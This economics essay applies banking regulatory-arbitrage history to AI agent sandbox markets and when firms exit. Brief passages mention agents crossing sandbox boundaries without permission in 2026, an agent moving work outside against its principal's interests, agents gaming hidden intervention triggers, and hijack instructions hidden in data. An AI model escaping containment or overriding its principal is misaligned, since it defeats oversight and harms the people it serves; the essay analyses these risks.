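The 60 percent figure is less solid than the county comparisons because the model has no direct measure of regulation. It assumes that the difference in service between banks and ordinary shadow banks stayed the same, and any loss of market share that this difference and interest rates can't explain is counted as the effect of regulation. If some banks became less willing to make mortgages after the crisis for other reasons, that would be counted as regulation too. Still, by these estimates, attributing all 20 points to regulation would overstate its effect by two-thirds.

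The model also suggests that a poor substitute can become a good one within about four years. Borrowers seem to have valued fintech lenders' service well below banks' in 2008, about equally by 2012, and more highly after that.

*Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) later found that shadow banks replace banks in making loans that are easy to sell, but not loans that the lender has to keep. Shadow banks have no deposits, so they need the money from selling one loan to make the next, and they depend heavily on government-backed buyers. Two mortgages that look much the same to a borrower can therefore have very different substitutes. For AI agents, an outside marketplace might similarly work well for small prepaid jobs but be unable to handle a job in which somebody has to put up a large guarantee for several months.

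### Switching between AI models

Nobody seems to have measured how readily users switch between agent markets, but there are estimates of how readily they switch between the language models that agents run on. These are relevant because model use is one of the main things an agent can buy, and because a firm's willingness to change models gives some idea of whether it would accept a different agent.

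*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Many companies sell access to the same open models, which anyone may download and run, so the paper compares providers that sold an identical model at different prices. When a provider raised its price by 1 percent, use of the model through that provider fell by about 1.1 percent in the short run.

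This response is surprisingly weak. If buyers saw the providers as interchangeable and paid attention to prices, a provider that charged more would lose nearly all its customers. But providers of the same model differ in speed and reliability, and many developers probably don't check prices every day. Some of the response may also come from OpenRouter rather than developers, because it can choose a provider automatically, partly on price. Agents that choose their own providers might make demand more sensitive to price in the same way. The estimate also doesn't show an operator where the lost traffic went, since some developers may have switched to a different model or used less.

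Differences between models appear to matter a great deal to buyers. For the same score on a widely used index of model performance, open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones, which only their developers and licensed partners can offer. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reported the same price difference in a 2026 update of their study. Yet open models' share of the text processed on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to only 45 percent in August, and was back at 25 percent by December. Demirer and colleagues think that more capable open models had narrowed the performance gap by the summer of 2025, but many buyers were still willing to pay ten times as much for a closed one.

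They suggest this might be because the index misses differences in quality that users notice, or because buyers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. In either case, an operator can't estimate d by comparing test scores. An outside agent might do equally well on every benchmark and still be worth much less to a particular firm.

Firms also tend to stick with one model. On Azure, just over half used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of those that used several still gave more than 90 percent of their business to one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an earlier study that the larger one replaced, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. But developers on OpenRouter have chosen a service designed to make switching easy, so they are likely to switch more than most. The operator of an agent market would probably overestimate switching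 in the same way if it surveyed only users who already had accounts elsewhere.

This loyalty doesn't last when a better model appears. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. But new models do not always take users from rivals. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly replaced older ones. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular, use of other models did not immediately fall. A successful new agent market might likewise attract work that nobody had been doing in the sandbox.

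Whether an outside market is a close substitute also depends on the kind of work. Developers use some of the most capable models for programming and much weaker ones for translation and trivia. A sandbox with only the best agents may be uniquely attractive to programmers, but translators could move to a market with mediocre agents and hardly notice the difference.

### Outside twins for agent activities

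The same test can be applied to each agent activity in a sandbox economy by asking what the user would otherwise do. That alternative may not involve an agent market.

Shopping is the easiest case. Most shops already have a website where a firm or household can buy the same goods by card. Some shops block outside agents, so a person may have to place the order, and the cost of that person's time is a larger share of a small purchase. If an order takes five minutes and the buyer's time is worth $20 an hour, the time costs $1.67, which is 33 cents per $100 on a $500 hotel booking but more than $8 per $100 on a $20 grocery order. The website is therefore a close substitute for large purchases but a poor one for frequent small purchases, unless the shop admits agents.

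Buyers can negotiate with each other in the holiday example, but not on the website. In an ordinary checkout, customers don't get paid for wanting the room less.

Data and computing power have the closest substitutes. A developer can usually buy them directly from a seller through a programming interface, often from the same seller the agent would have used inside the sandbox. Demirer and colleagues found that some open models had more than 20 providers, and that closed models cost nearly the same wherever they were sold. The buyer must open an account with each seller, however, and card fees would take much of a 32-cent purchase, the average size of a payment on x402. Prepaid credit avoids most of these problems. OpenRouter charges 5.5 percent for credit that works across all its models, which lets a buyer use a single account. Information that the sandbox itself produces, such as records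 of how agents have behaved, may not be for sale anywhere else.

Hiring another agent is less clear-cut. A rival marketplace may list the same agent. The work would then be just as good, and the user would lose only the sandbox's wider choice of agents and the agent's track record there. But rival marketplaces are still small, so many specialised agents may be hard to find on them. A firm could also buy access to a model and run its own agent. This is probably as good as hiring one to summarise documents, but it won't replace an agent that has private data or unusual tools.

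A human contractor is another possible substitute. People can do most of the work that firms would now give to agents, and they do some of it better, but they are slower and can't profitably take on jobs worth a few cents. Suppose a firm can have a contract checked by an agent for $5 or by a lawyer for $300. If the contract is worth $1 million, the extra $295 is about 3 cents per $100 at stake, and the firm might not mind paying it. But it is $5,900 per $100 spent on the agent. An operator would have to choose one of these measures, and should use it for the costs of the rule too. On either measure, the lawyer is a close substitute only if the rule adds hundreds of dollars to the cost of each check, or if the firm trusts the lawyer more.

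The last activity is trading a token that exists only inside the sandbox, such as the agents' own currency in the holiday example. If nobody outside accepts the token, agents have nowhere else to trade it. Tomašev and colleagues think such a currency could help insulate the rest of the economy, but they also consider letting people exchange it for ordinary money under supervision. Such exchange could weaken the barrier by giving outsiders a reason to make private deals in the token, such as paying cash today for a promise of tokens later.

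| Activity inside the sandbox | Outside twin | What the user loses | Close substitute in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying goods | Ordinary web checkout | Time spent ordering; negotiation with other buyers | Yes for large purchases, less so for small ones |
| Buying data or computing power | Direct programming interface | A single account; easy payment of very small sums | Yes, except for data that only the sandbox has |
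| Hiring another agent | Rival marketplace | Choice of agents; track records | Only where the rival lists suitable agents |
| Hiring another agent | The firm's own agent, run on a purchased model | Specialised tools and private data | Yes for routine work |
| Hiring another agent | Human contractor | Speed; low cost | Rarely, mostly for valuable work |
| Trading a token valued only inside | None | The whole activity | No |

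The answers in the last column are judgments, since nobody has yet run the trial described above on a real agent market. They suggest that Goodhart's first condition already holds for most shopping, nearly all purchases of data and computing power, and hiring agents for routine work. For hiring agents for specialised work, it will depend on whether rival marketplaces grow, which could happen quickly.

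The condition does not hold for inside-only tokens, but this gives an operator only limited protection, because users want the tokens for what they can get with them. If the operator put a heavy charge on token trades, no rival market in the same token would appear, but travellers could stop bidding for rooms through their assistants and book on the hotel's website instead. The operator would see token trading dry up without finding another market it had moved to.

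## Testing whether participants can move

Even an excellent substitute takes no business from a sandbox if nobody inside can switch to it. In finance, the participants who might move are depositors, borrowers and banks. In a sandbox, they are principals, agent developers, merchants and perhaps the agents themselves.

One firm can have several of these roles. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat a business as a principal too if it uses an agent to serve customers, so a hotel with its own booking agent is both a merchant and a principal. They also distinguish developers that build their own AI models, such as OpenAI, from those like Harvey and Sierra that adapt other companies' models for a particular use.

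Some participants may be able to move while others can't. Suppose a travel company could connect its agents to another market in an afternoon, but the hotels it uses deal only with agents from the sandbox. The company could move, but it couldn't book those hotels from the new market. A trade can move only if everyone involved can move, or if the others can replace whoever can't.

### Britain's corset

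Between 1973 and 1980, the British authorities repeatedly limited how fast banks could increase their interest-bearing deposits through the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. A bank that grew too fast had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, where it earned no interest (Bank of England, 1982, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*). For most of the scheme's life, the required share was 5 percent of the first slice of excess growth, rising to 50 percent of any growth more than 5 percentage points over the limit. At the top rate, a bank could lend at most half of each extra deposit but still had to pay interest on all of it.

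Borrowers and lenders got around the corset with bank bills. Normally a company would borrow from its bank, and the bank would raise the money by taking a deposit. Instead, the company could issue a bill, a promise to pay a fixed sum on a certain date, and its bank would guarantee it. An investor who would otherwise have made the deposit bought the bill. The company still got its money, and the investor had something about as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. But the bank had neither taken a deposit nor made a loan, so the corset didn't apply. For some companies, switching to bills cost almost nothing.

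The bills held outside the banks became known as the "bill leak", and anyone could estimate its size from published figures. It grew from about £350 million to £500 million the first time the corset was in force, from December 1973 to February 1975, and from £320 million to £430 million the second time, from November 1976 to August 1977. The third time, from June 1978 to June 1980, it grew from £710 million in the third quarter of 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. It fell back below £500 million after the corset ended, and £1,000 million of the fall came in a single month. This reversal is good evidence that the corset caused most of the growth, because companies that had simply come to prefer bills would have kept using them.

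The Bank of England (1980) reported at the time that the corset had diverted substantial lending away from the usual banking channels, and that recorded money supply growth was therefore much too low.

The third corset leaked more partly because it was tighter. Demand for credit was strong, and banks that had paid very little in penalties until late 1979 had £242 million in penalty deposits at the Bank of England by June 1980. They also had less room to use an easier way around the corset. Earlier, they could pass some of their lending to discount houses, which dealt in short-term debt and were exempt. But a discount house could hold assets of this kind worth no more than 20 times its capital, and the houses were close to that limit once the corset began to constrain the banks. Similarly, a marketplace outside an agent sandbox might be open to everyone but able to handle only a fraction of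 the sandbox's work.

Moving also gets easier with time. The Bank of England argues that a temporary control may have a real effect because people need time to build alternative markets, pay the set-up costs and learn how to use them. It suggests that such controls might have to change every few years to stay effective. The moving cost, m, in the formula for leaving therefore depends on how long a firm expects a rule to last. In the earlier example, a firm with $100,000 of work would pay $10 per $100 to move it. If the firm has that much work every month and expects the rule to last two years, as the third corset did, the cost falls to about 42 cents per $100.

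The end of the corset fits this reasoning. The Bank of England's *Credit control notice* (1980) announced on 26 March that the scheme would end in June. Over the next few months, more banks grew fast enough to incur penalties, some at the higher rates. The Bank of England thinks some may have been willing to pay the penalties for a short time to keep or increase their market share.

### The end of exchange controls

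A participant's ability to move can also change suddenly while the rule stays the same. For most of the 1970s, exchange controls restricted British residents' deposits and borrowing at banks abroad. The government relaxed the controls in June 1979 and abolished them in October. The corset covered only banks in Britain, so in principle every large deposit above the penalty-free amount could now go abroad. The Governor of the Bank of England asked British banks not to use this route, but he had no such influence over foreign banks.

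British companies and households increased their sterling deposits with banks abroad, and their borrowing from them, by only around £0.6 billion after the controls were relaxed. These amounts fell by £0.2 billion in the quarter after the corset ended, but then rose again. The bill leak, by contrast, collapsed and stayed small. Much of the movement abroad therefore probably had little to do with the corset. People were using their new freedom for other reasons, including to avoid a separate reserve requirement that made deposits in Britain more expensive for banks.

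But the authorities could not have known that so little money would move. The prospect of a much larger flow weakened the case for the corset, and they abolished it eight months after exchange controls ended. The operator of an agent sandbox could face the same uncertainty if a large outside marketplace adopted the sandbox's technical standards. Connecting to that marketplace would suddenly become easy for everyone, even though the operator had changed no rules.

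The corset also affected similar banks differently. It applied to each bank separately and exempted the smallest, so a large banking group could move business to a small bank it owned. An independent specialist bank had no such affiliate. During the third corset, the exempt banks grew disproportionately fast.

The Bank of England doubted that extending the corset to bills would have solved the problem. Companies might have lent to one another directly, or large ones might have issued bills without a bank's guarantee. Either would have been harder to measure than the bill leak.

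### Banks on both sides of the boundary

A bank that guaranteed a company's bill was still in effect lending, because it would have to pay if the company didn't. Before the financial crisis, banks used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale.

In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A conduit is a separate legal entity, usually run by a large bank, which they call its sponsor. Conduits bought assets such as mortgages and bundles of loans, which typically took three to five years to pay off, and funded them by selling commercial paper, debt that came due in 30 days or less, so they had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The total amount of this paper outstanding grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

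Investors accepted this paper because the sponsoring bank guaranteed it. Under the most common type of guarantee, a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay investors if the conduit couldn't, unless the conduit's assets were already in default. Regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash, not for bad loans, so they required little capital for it. But banks defined default so that the paper almost always came due before the assets counted as in default, which left them exposed to nearly all the losses. Under a rule US regulators confirmed in July 2004, a bank needed only a tenth of the capital it would have needed for the same assets on its own balance sheet.

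Acharya and colleagues give several reasons to think capital rules drove this business. It stopped growing in late 2001, when American accounting authorities began to reconsider how banks should report conduits, and began growing rapidly again after the July 2004 decision. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, while sponsors under looser capital rules showed no such change. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for conduits as for ordinary assets, and their banks set up none.

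Their most convincing evidence comes from comparing two kinds of guarantee. Banks with less capital relative to their assets tended to have more conduit business with liquidity guarantees. They didn't tend to have more with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but didn't reduce the capital banks had to hold. If these banks had just wanted more investments, we would expect them to have used more of both.

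They also estimate that conduits wouldn't have been profitable without the saving. Holding the assets on the balance sheet would have raised a bank's annual funding cost by about 0.4 percent of the assets' value, whereas conduits earned roughly 0.1 percent. The estimate is rough because the earnings figure comes from only two banks.

In August 2007, investors began to refuse new paper, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. By the end of 2008, conduits had failed to repay only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007, and none of the paper with a liquidity or credit guarantee. Acharya and colleagues had no public data on the actual losses, so they assumed that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. On that assumption, they estimate that the sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors less than $6 billion. The guarantees left most of the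 losses with the banks, whatever the true percentage.

Goodhart (2008), in *The Regulatory Response to the Financial Crisis*, called the banks' strategy "originate and pretend to distribute". He pointed out that a bank might support a conduit to protect its reputation even if it had no legal duty to do so. Similarly, if a sandboxed firm's agents cheated customers in an outside market, the firm might compensate those customers to keep the trust of its customers inside the sandbox. The cost of doing so could leave it unable to meet its obligations inside.

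### Exit, non-entry and straddling

The conduits show that activity can cross a boundary while the participant stays where it is. Activity exits when it moves from inside the boundary to outside. Non-entry occurs when activity that would have come inside is set up outside from the start. A participant straddles the boundary when it keeps a place inside but does some of its business outside. For example, a firm straddles the boundary if it moves half its translation jobs from the sandbox to another market. The jobs have exited, but the firm is still on the operator's list of members.

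Straddling can be worthwhile even when leaving isn't. In the earlier example of a strict rule with a poor outside substitute, the firm stayed because leaving would have saved it a net $3 per $100 of work and cost it $4. Now suppose the firm already has an outside account, so it avoids the $1 moving cost, and it keeps the $1 benefit of the rule because outside customers trust it as a member of the sandbox. Moving the work now saves it $4 and costs it $3, so the firm moves it outside.

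An operator that lets members advertise their good standing in the sandbox may be helping them win business outside it. Banks benefited from their regulated status in a similar way. Investors in their conduits relied on the banks' strength, while the conduits' assets escaped most of the capital requirement.

Operators might try to prevent exit by charging firms to leave or by refusing to hand over their data. This raises the moving cost only for firms already inside, but it can also deter newcomers from joining. In the example above, the rule's net cost and the loss from using the substitute are both $3, so a newcomer that could join either market at the same cost would have no reason to prefer one. Suppose the operator then introduces an exit charge of $2 per $100 of work, and the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of paying it. Joining the sandbox would then have an added expected cost of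 50 cents, so the newcomer would set up outside.

A sandbox can empty even if no work moves out, because new projects can start elsewhere. Suppose a fifth of the work inside finishes each year and new projects normally replace it. If all the new projects start outside, only about half the original work will remain after three years. Some of those new projects may belong to existing members who have kept their old work inside.

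### What holds participants in place

A track record ties sellers to a sandbox more than it ties buyers. An agent that has completed 500 jobs can usually charge more than an unknown one, but if the operator owns the record, the agent has to build a new one in another market. A firm that only hires agents loses less by leaving, although it may have to learn which agents to trust in the new market. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents use verifiable credentials, digital certificates that other parties can check. These could make a sandbox safer, but if outside markets accepted them, an agent could keep its reputation when it left.

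Stored memory makes it harder for users to move, because a new assistant has to learn their preferences again. How much harder depends on the task. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a home with buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to a new agent. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including schools, the journey to work and the style of the house, and so has more to lose by starting again. If the developer stores the memory, the user can take the same assistant to another market, but if the operator stores it, the user may have to teach a new assistant from scratch.

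Firms also have to connect an agent market to their own systems, such as those for ordering and accounts. Common protocols make this cheaper. Agent2Agent lets agents from different developers communicate, and the Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to outside tools and data. A firm that connects to the sandbox through these protocols can probably reuse much of the work elsewhere. However, a protocol doesn't give an agent permission to trade, and an outside market may still refuse to admit it.

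An inside currency delays a firm's exit but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a firm holds $5,000 worth of the agents' own currency, and the operator takes 10 percent to exchange it for ordinary money. Leaving at once would cost the firm $500, but it could avoid this fee by spending its balance before it leaves. Falling balances might give the operator some warning of exits, although they could also mean that firms have found more to buy.

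Software is easier to move than almost anything a bank owns, because a developer can copy it and run one copy inside the sandbox and another outside. But a copied agent doesn't automatically get the original's accounts, access to private data or authority to spend money. These can keep an agent in a sandbox even when its code could run elsewhere.

An operator could measure the cost of moving by paying a few participants of each type to take one real job outside, and then a second. If the first job costs a firm $8,000 in staff time and the second costs $50, most of the $8,000 went to setting up the connection. The operator should then find out how many members already have a working account elsewhere, since the relevant figure for them is $50.

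### What agents can decide for themselves

At present, the principal usually chooses the market an agent uses. The agent needs an account, a means of payment and permission to use them, and it generally gets all three from the principal. The principal may specify one market, approve several or let the agent choose. An agent with several approved markets can move work between them, but the principal has already decided that those markets are acceptable.

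Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents have to learn when to act alone and when to defer to their principals. An agent can get this wrong when choosing a market. Suppose a rule costs $4 per $100 of work and brings benefits worth $3, while an outside market is 50 cents worse and costs $1 to reach. The principal would stay, because leaving saves a net $1 and costs $1.50. But if the principal has told its agent only to minimise fees, the agent may count the $4, ignore the protection it pays for, and take the work outside against the principal's interests.

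Developers may have more influence over the choice of marketplace than either agents or principals. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents could be systematically biased towards certain marketplaces. They also note that a firm can copy an improvement to one agent across many others. A developer with 10,000 customers could change their agents' default marketplace in the same way, redirecting much of their work in a single update, and many customers might not notice. An operator that surveyed only principals would miss the developer's influence.

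In 2026, AI agents also crossed test boundaries without permission. These were security breaches, not responses to returns, so the remedy is better security. Lowering a fee or improving membership benefits might bring back a principal who has moved to another market. A strict rule might conceivably prompt a breach if it stops an agent from completing its task, but the operator should still record the breach as a security failure and leave it out of any estimate of lost business.

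### Who is mobile

The table applies these points to each type of participant. The answers are judgments based on what moving involves, because there is no good record yet of participants leaving an agent sandbox.

| Participant | What holds it inside | What helps it move | Can it take existing work out? | Can it start new work outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm using agents | Connections to its own systems; stored memory | Enough work to spread the cost; outside accounts | Yes, often while staying a member | Yes |
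| Small firm or household | Set-up costs; stored memory | A developer that handles the move | Rarely without help | Yes, if joining is easy |
| Agent developer | Its agents' track records | Copyable software; common protocols | Yes, often while staying a member | Yes |
| Merchant | Customers who buy only inside | Its own website and other sales channels | Yes, if its customers will follow | Yes |
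| Agent acting alone | Accounts and permissions | Freedom to choose a market | Only if its principal allows it | Only if its principal allows it |

Large firms and developers are the most mobile. Merchants that sell online are usually mobile too, and many already sell outside. A hotel can't move its building, but it can take bookings through many markets. Small firms and households are much less likely to move existing work unless their developer moves it for them. A specialist agent with an excellent record may also be unable to move if no other market recognises that record, even though its developer could copy the software in minutes.

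Newcomers can move more easily than established participants because they have no records, memory or balances to leave behind. An operator testing whether participants can move should therefore also talk to firms that are about to start using agents.

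## Measuring the return gap across the boundary

A firm that can move its agents out of a sandbox still needs a reason to do so. In the formula for leaving, that reason is the return gap, c − b, where c is what the inside rules cost the firm and b is the value of the benefits it can get only inside. An operator that looks only at c will overestimate how many firms will leave.

An operator can also understate the gap by counting a benefit at its full value when the firm could buy it for less outside. Suppose a rule costs a firm $4 per $100 of work and gives it protection against bad sellers that it values at $3. If an insurer in the outside market sells similar protection for $1, the gap is $3, because a firm that leaves saves $4 and pays $1 for insurance. Subtracting the full $3 value from the $4 cost would put the gap at only $1.

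### What banks get in return for regulation

Banks accept supervision and get deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. In *Shadow Banking and the Four Pillars of Traditional Financial Intermediation*, Farhi and Tirole (2018) ask why these go together, since a government could sell insurance to any financial firm. They argue that a bank with a promise of rescue has less reason to be careful, and that supervision makes the promise cheaper to keep by limiting the risks the bank takes.

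In their model, a bank invests in a project and may need more cash halfway through. The government will rescue some banks it never promised to help, because their failure would hurt the small firms that borrow from them, but only when public money is fairly cheap to raise. It can also promise in advance to rescue a bank when money is expensive. Any bank may refuse both the supervision and the promise and become a shadow bank. In simplified notation, the most the government can charge for the two together without driving the bank out is

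pπs + r − c.

Here p is the chance that public money is expensive, π is the chance that the bank needs cash, and s is what survival is worth to the bank. The extra amount investors put into a supervised bank because it takes less risk is r, and c is the cost of supervision.

The figures in this example are invented and are per $100 invested. If p is 1/4, π is 1/5 and s is $40, the promise of rescue is worth $2. If r is 60 cents and c is $1.50, the bank will pay up to $1.10 for the promise and supervision together. It would refuse supervision alone, which would leave it 90 cents worse off. The promise alone would be worth less than $2, because investors would expect an unsupervised bank to take more risk. If that expectation costs the bank 80 cents, the promise alone is worth $1.20. The separate values add up to 30 cents, but the package is worth $1.10 because supervision removes the 80-cent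 penalty.

The promise of rescue is an advantage of being inside the boundary only when public money is expensive, because governments rescue shadow banks anyway when it is cheap. Savers outside the boundary may also get free protection, as those in American money market funds did. If savers expect this, deposit insurance gives them less reason to stay with a bank.

A government can also widen the gap by regulating firms more strictly while reducing the benefits they get in return. After the 2008 crisis, American reforms gave the Federal Reserve much more authority over the securities-dealing arms of large banking groups, but made it much harder for the Fed to lend to them in a crisis. Farhi and Tirole think this was a mistake, because access to emergency loans is a good reason to regulate such firms more strictly. An operator would make the same mistake if it tightened its checks on agents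 while closing its service for settling disputes.

Their model leaves out the costs of moving and does not estimate the gap for real banks. The gap is easier to see when a rule limits a price.

### The ceiling on deposit interest

Regulation Q, an American rule from the 1930s, capped the interest that banks could pay on savings deposits. When market rates rose above the cap, savers who stayed with a bank lost the difference. Money market funds could pass market rates on to small savers.

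The table compares the interest rate cap on ordinary bank savings accounts with the average yield on three-month Treasury bills, from Federal Reserve data. Fund assets are year-end totals from the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade body.

| Year | Cap (%) | Treasury bill yield (%) | Difference (points) | Fund assets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.00 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
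| 1978 | 5.00 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| 1979 | 5.00, then 5.25 from July | 10.1 | 4.9 | 45.2 |
| 1980 | 5.25 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 76.4 |
| 1981 | 5.25 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 186.2 |
| 1982 | 5.25 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 219.8 |

The difference in the table is larger than the return gap, because a saver who moved to a fund also gave up deposit insurance. Funds also charged fees, which belong in d. In 1977, these probably cancelled out the 0.3 points, and the funds were still tiny. Their assets almost tripled in 1978 and quadrupled in 1979.

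The cap hardly changed in these years, but it became a heavier burden because market rates rose. A regulator who looked only for rule changes would have missed the cause. The funds kept growing in 1982 even as the gap narrowed to 5.4 points, because many savers had not yet moved and still had plenty of reason to.

Wealthier savers had less to gain from a money market fund. From June 1978, banks could offer six-month certificates with a return linked to Treasury bills, but the minimum deposit was $10,000. So the gap was widest for people with a few thousand dollars, who had too little to buy a certificate or a Treasury bill directly.

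The growth of the funds alone does not prove that the cap caused it, because the funds were a new product and some of their money came from investors who would otherwise have bought Treasury bills themselves. Better evidence came after December 1982, when banks began to offer insured accounts with no cap and fund assets fell to about $179 billion by the end of 1983. Lower market rates may have contributed, but the fall is what we would expect if many savers had joined the funds because of the cap and preferred an insured account once it paid a similar return.

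### Interest on stablecoins

A similar dispute is now under way over stablecoins. Stablecoin issuers hold reserves, largely in short-term government debt, and earn interest on them. The GENIUS Act, which became law in the United States in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, bars issuers from paying interest to holders. But cryptocurrency exchanges offer rewards to customers who keep stablecoins with them, sometimes out of income that the issuer shares with the exchange. Banks want lawmakers to stop these rewards, and the exchanges want to keep offering them.

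In 2025, Coinbase paid about 4 percent on holdings of the stablecoin USDC, while a typical American checking account paid almost nothing. On $10,000, the difference was about $400 a year. A customer who valued deposit insurance at $150 a year would have a return gap of $250, before allowing for the inconvenience of paying rent and bills from an exchange account. Money market funds paid about as much as Coinbase, yet Americans still kept very large sums in accounts that paid next to nothing, so many people evidently don't move their money for a gap of this size.

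Estimates of the deposits banks could lose to stablecoins vary widely. In April 2025, the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of financial firms that advises the US Treasury, identified $6.6 trillion of deposits as at risk. Banking groups have quoted this figure as a possible loss. A study by the consultancy Charles River Associates for Coinbase that same year found no statistically significant link between the growth of the stablecoin USDC and deposits at community banks.

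The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. The $6.6 trillion is roughly the amount people hold in accounts for making payments, so it is an estimate of how much could move, not how much would move at any particular reward. The Coinbase study covered a period when the stablecoin market was small and few depositors used it. Forecasting the loss would require knowing how many depositors would switch at a gap of 1, 2 or 4 percent, which neither finding measures.

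The Act also shows how a third party can restore a return that a rule has taken away. For example, an operator might ban sellers inside a sandbox from paying rebates to the agents that choose them. If a seller can pay the agent's developer instead, and the developer passes the money on, the rule has mainly changed who pays the rebate.

### Pricing the rules of a sandbox

The rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agent markets would cost participants money. The operator would require human approval and vetted data gateways, and might put a very small tax on every interaction between agents to discourage spam. An agent would deposit a bond before taking high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that it had been malicious or negligent. Tomašev and colleagues' earlier paper also discusses a separate currency for agents, which would add a charge or a wait whenever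 a firm exchanged it for ordinary money.

One published price gives some idea of what a gateway might cost. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes a shared service that would let agents find and use websites' own data interfaces without operating a browser, for $0.001 to $0.005 per search. The service is worth using if its search, set-up and per-use fees total less than the cost of working out how to get the data from scratch. A gateway could therefore save a firm money if browsing is slow enough. But a sandbox's gateway would probably cost more, because it would also have to check the data for hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent.

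The table uses the example of an invented firm whose agents hire other agents for 1,000 jobs a month at $100 each. The sellers post the bonds and add the cost to their prices.

| Item | Assumption | $ per $100 of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 2 minutes per job at $30 an hour | 1.00 |
| Data gateway | 40 searches per job at $0.005 | 0.20 |
| Delay | 1 job in 200 is useless by the time it gets approval | 0.50 |
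| Interaction tax | 50 messages per job at a tenth of a cent | 0.05 |
| Bond | $100 tied up for 30 days at 10 percent a year | 0.82 |
| Currency exchange | 1 percent charge on half the money | 0.50 |
| **Total cost, c** | | **3.07** |
| Verified identity | Saves a $5 check on 1 job in 10 | 0.50 |
| Dispute settlement | 2 percent of jobs fail; recovers 80 percent of the price, against 20 percent outside | 1.20 |
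| Access | On 1 job in 20, the best seller deals only with verified agents; the next best is $6 worse | 0.30 |
| Liability cover | Pays for a $5,000 accident on 1 job in 10,000 | 0.50 |
| **Total inside benefit, b** | | **2.50** |
| **Return gap, c − b** | | **0.57** |

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a good substitute, that the outside market is 50 cents worse and moving costs $1. The firm stays because the gap of 57 cents is less than the total of $1.50. If each approval took four minutes instead of two, the gap would rise to $1.57 and the firm would leave.

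Human approval is the largest cost in the table, and it is proportionally highest for small purchases. A $1 check adds 0.01% to the cost of a $10,000 job, but about 300% to the cost of a 32-cent purchase, the average payment on x402. An operator could hardly approve such purchases one at a time. It might approve batches or a monthly budget instead, but that would be a different check.

Some charges also benefit other participants. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a fee for adding data to a shared database, which would be high for data that mostly repeats what is already there and low for data that is new and verifiable. An agent that adds useful data would pay little, and its searches would become cheaper and more accurate because others would add less clutter. The fee would therefore encourage such agents to stay and careless ones to leave.

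Other costs are hard for a firm to predict. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents could otherwise behave just well enough to avoid one. This makes sense for safety, but it means a firm can't tell how often its agents will be slowed or halted. A cautious firm will assume more interruptions than occur, so it will estimate a larger gap than the operator does.

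### What insiders would get

The benefits are harder to estimate than the costs because most of them are avoided losses. Under the proposed rules, an agent could enter the market only after the operator had linked its digital identity to a verified legal owner, so a buyer inside the market would know whom to pursue if a job went wrong. The contract could also hold back payment until an AI judge had checked the work, and a forfeited bond could go to the person harmed. A firm that has never lost money to a dishonest agent may value these protections at zero.

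Gong argues that financial infrastructure for agents is valuable because it lets people safely delegate more kinds of actions. A firm might let an agent spend $10,000 on its own in a market with verified sellers, but only $100 in an open one. The inside benefit then includes the profit on purchases the firm would not otherwise let its agents make.

Some of these benefits may not last. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to verify identities and enforce contracts. This would reduce the operator's costs but also help outside markets. If checking a new seller's identity cost 50 cents instead of $5, verified identity would be worth only 5 cents per $100 to the firm in the table. The gap would then rise from 57 cents to $1.02, even if the rules stayed the same.

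Access counts toward b only if it depends on the rules, as when a seller deals only with verified agents. The number of agents in a market is a poor measure of access. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that AI agents can fill both sides of a market, making it look busy while the results are unsafe. A firm that judges an outside market like this by its number of sellers might overrate it until the work goes wrong.

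If the operator runs a liability insurance pool and charges members a premium, the premium counts in c and the cover counts in b. If an outside insurer would sell the firm the same policy, the cover adds to b only what that policy would cost.

### When the sandbox becomes more valuable

Whether a more valuable sandbox holds on to its participants better depends on where the extra value comes from.

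Extra value that comes from the rules gives a firm more reason to stay. Suppose more good sellers deal only with verified agents, so that the firm in the table needs a verified agent for 1 job in 5 instead of 1 in 20. Access is then worth $1.20 per $100 instead of 30 cents, and the gap falls from 57 cents to minus 33 cents. The rules now benefit the firm on balance, as in Goodhart's exception for rules that raise profits.

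If the extra value is equally available in both places, as when a better AI model comes out, it doesn't change the gap by itself. But a fixed limit inside the sandbox can turn it into a reason to leave. Suppose the operator limits each firm to 1,000 jobs a month and the firm in the table earns $2 on each job. At first the firm has only 1,000 jobs to offer, so the limit costs it nothing. Then better agents make another 500 jobs worthwhile. Staying entirely inside now costs the firm $1,000 a month, or $1 for every $100 of its existing work, which raises the gap to $1.57. The cap on deposit interest likewise became more costly as market rates rose. In practice, the firm might keep its 1,000 jobs inside and send only the new ones elsewhere, so the operator would see a full market and conclude that nothing was wrong.

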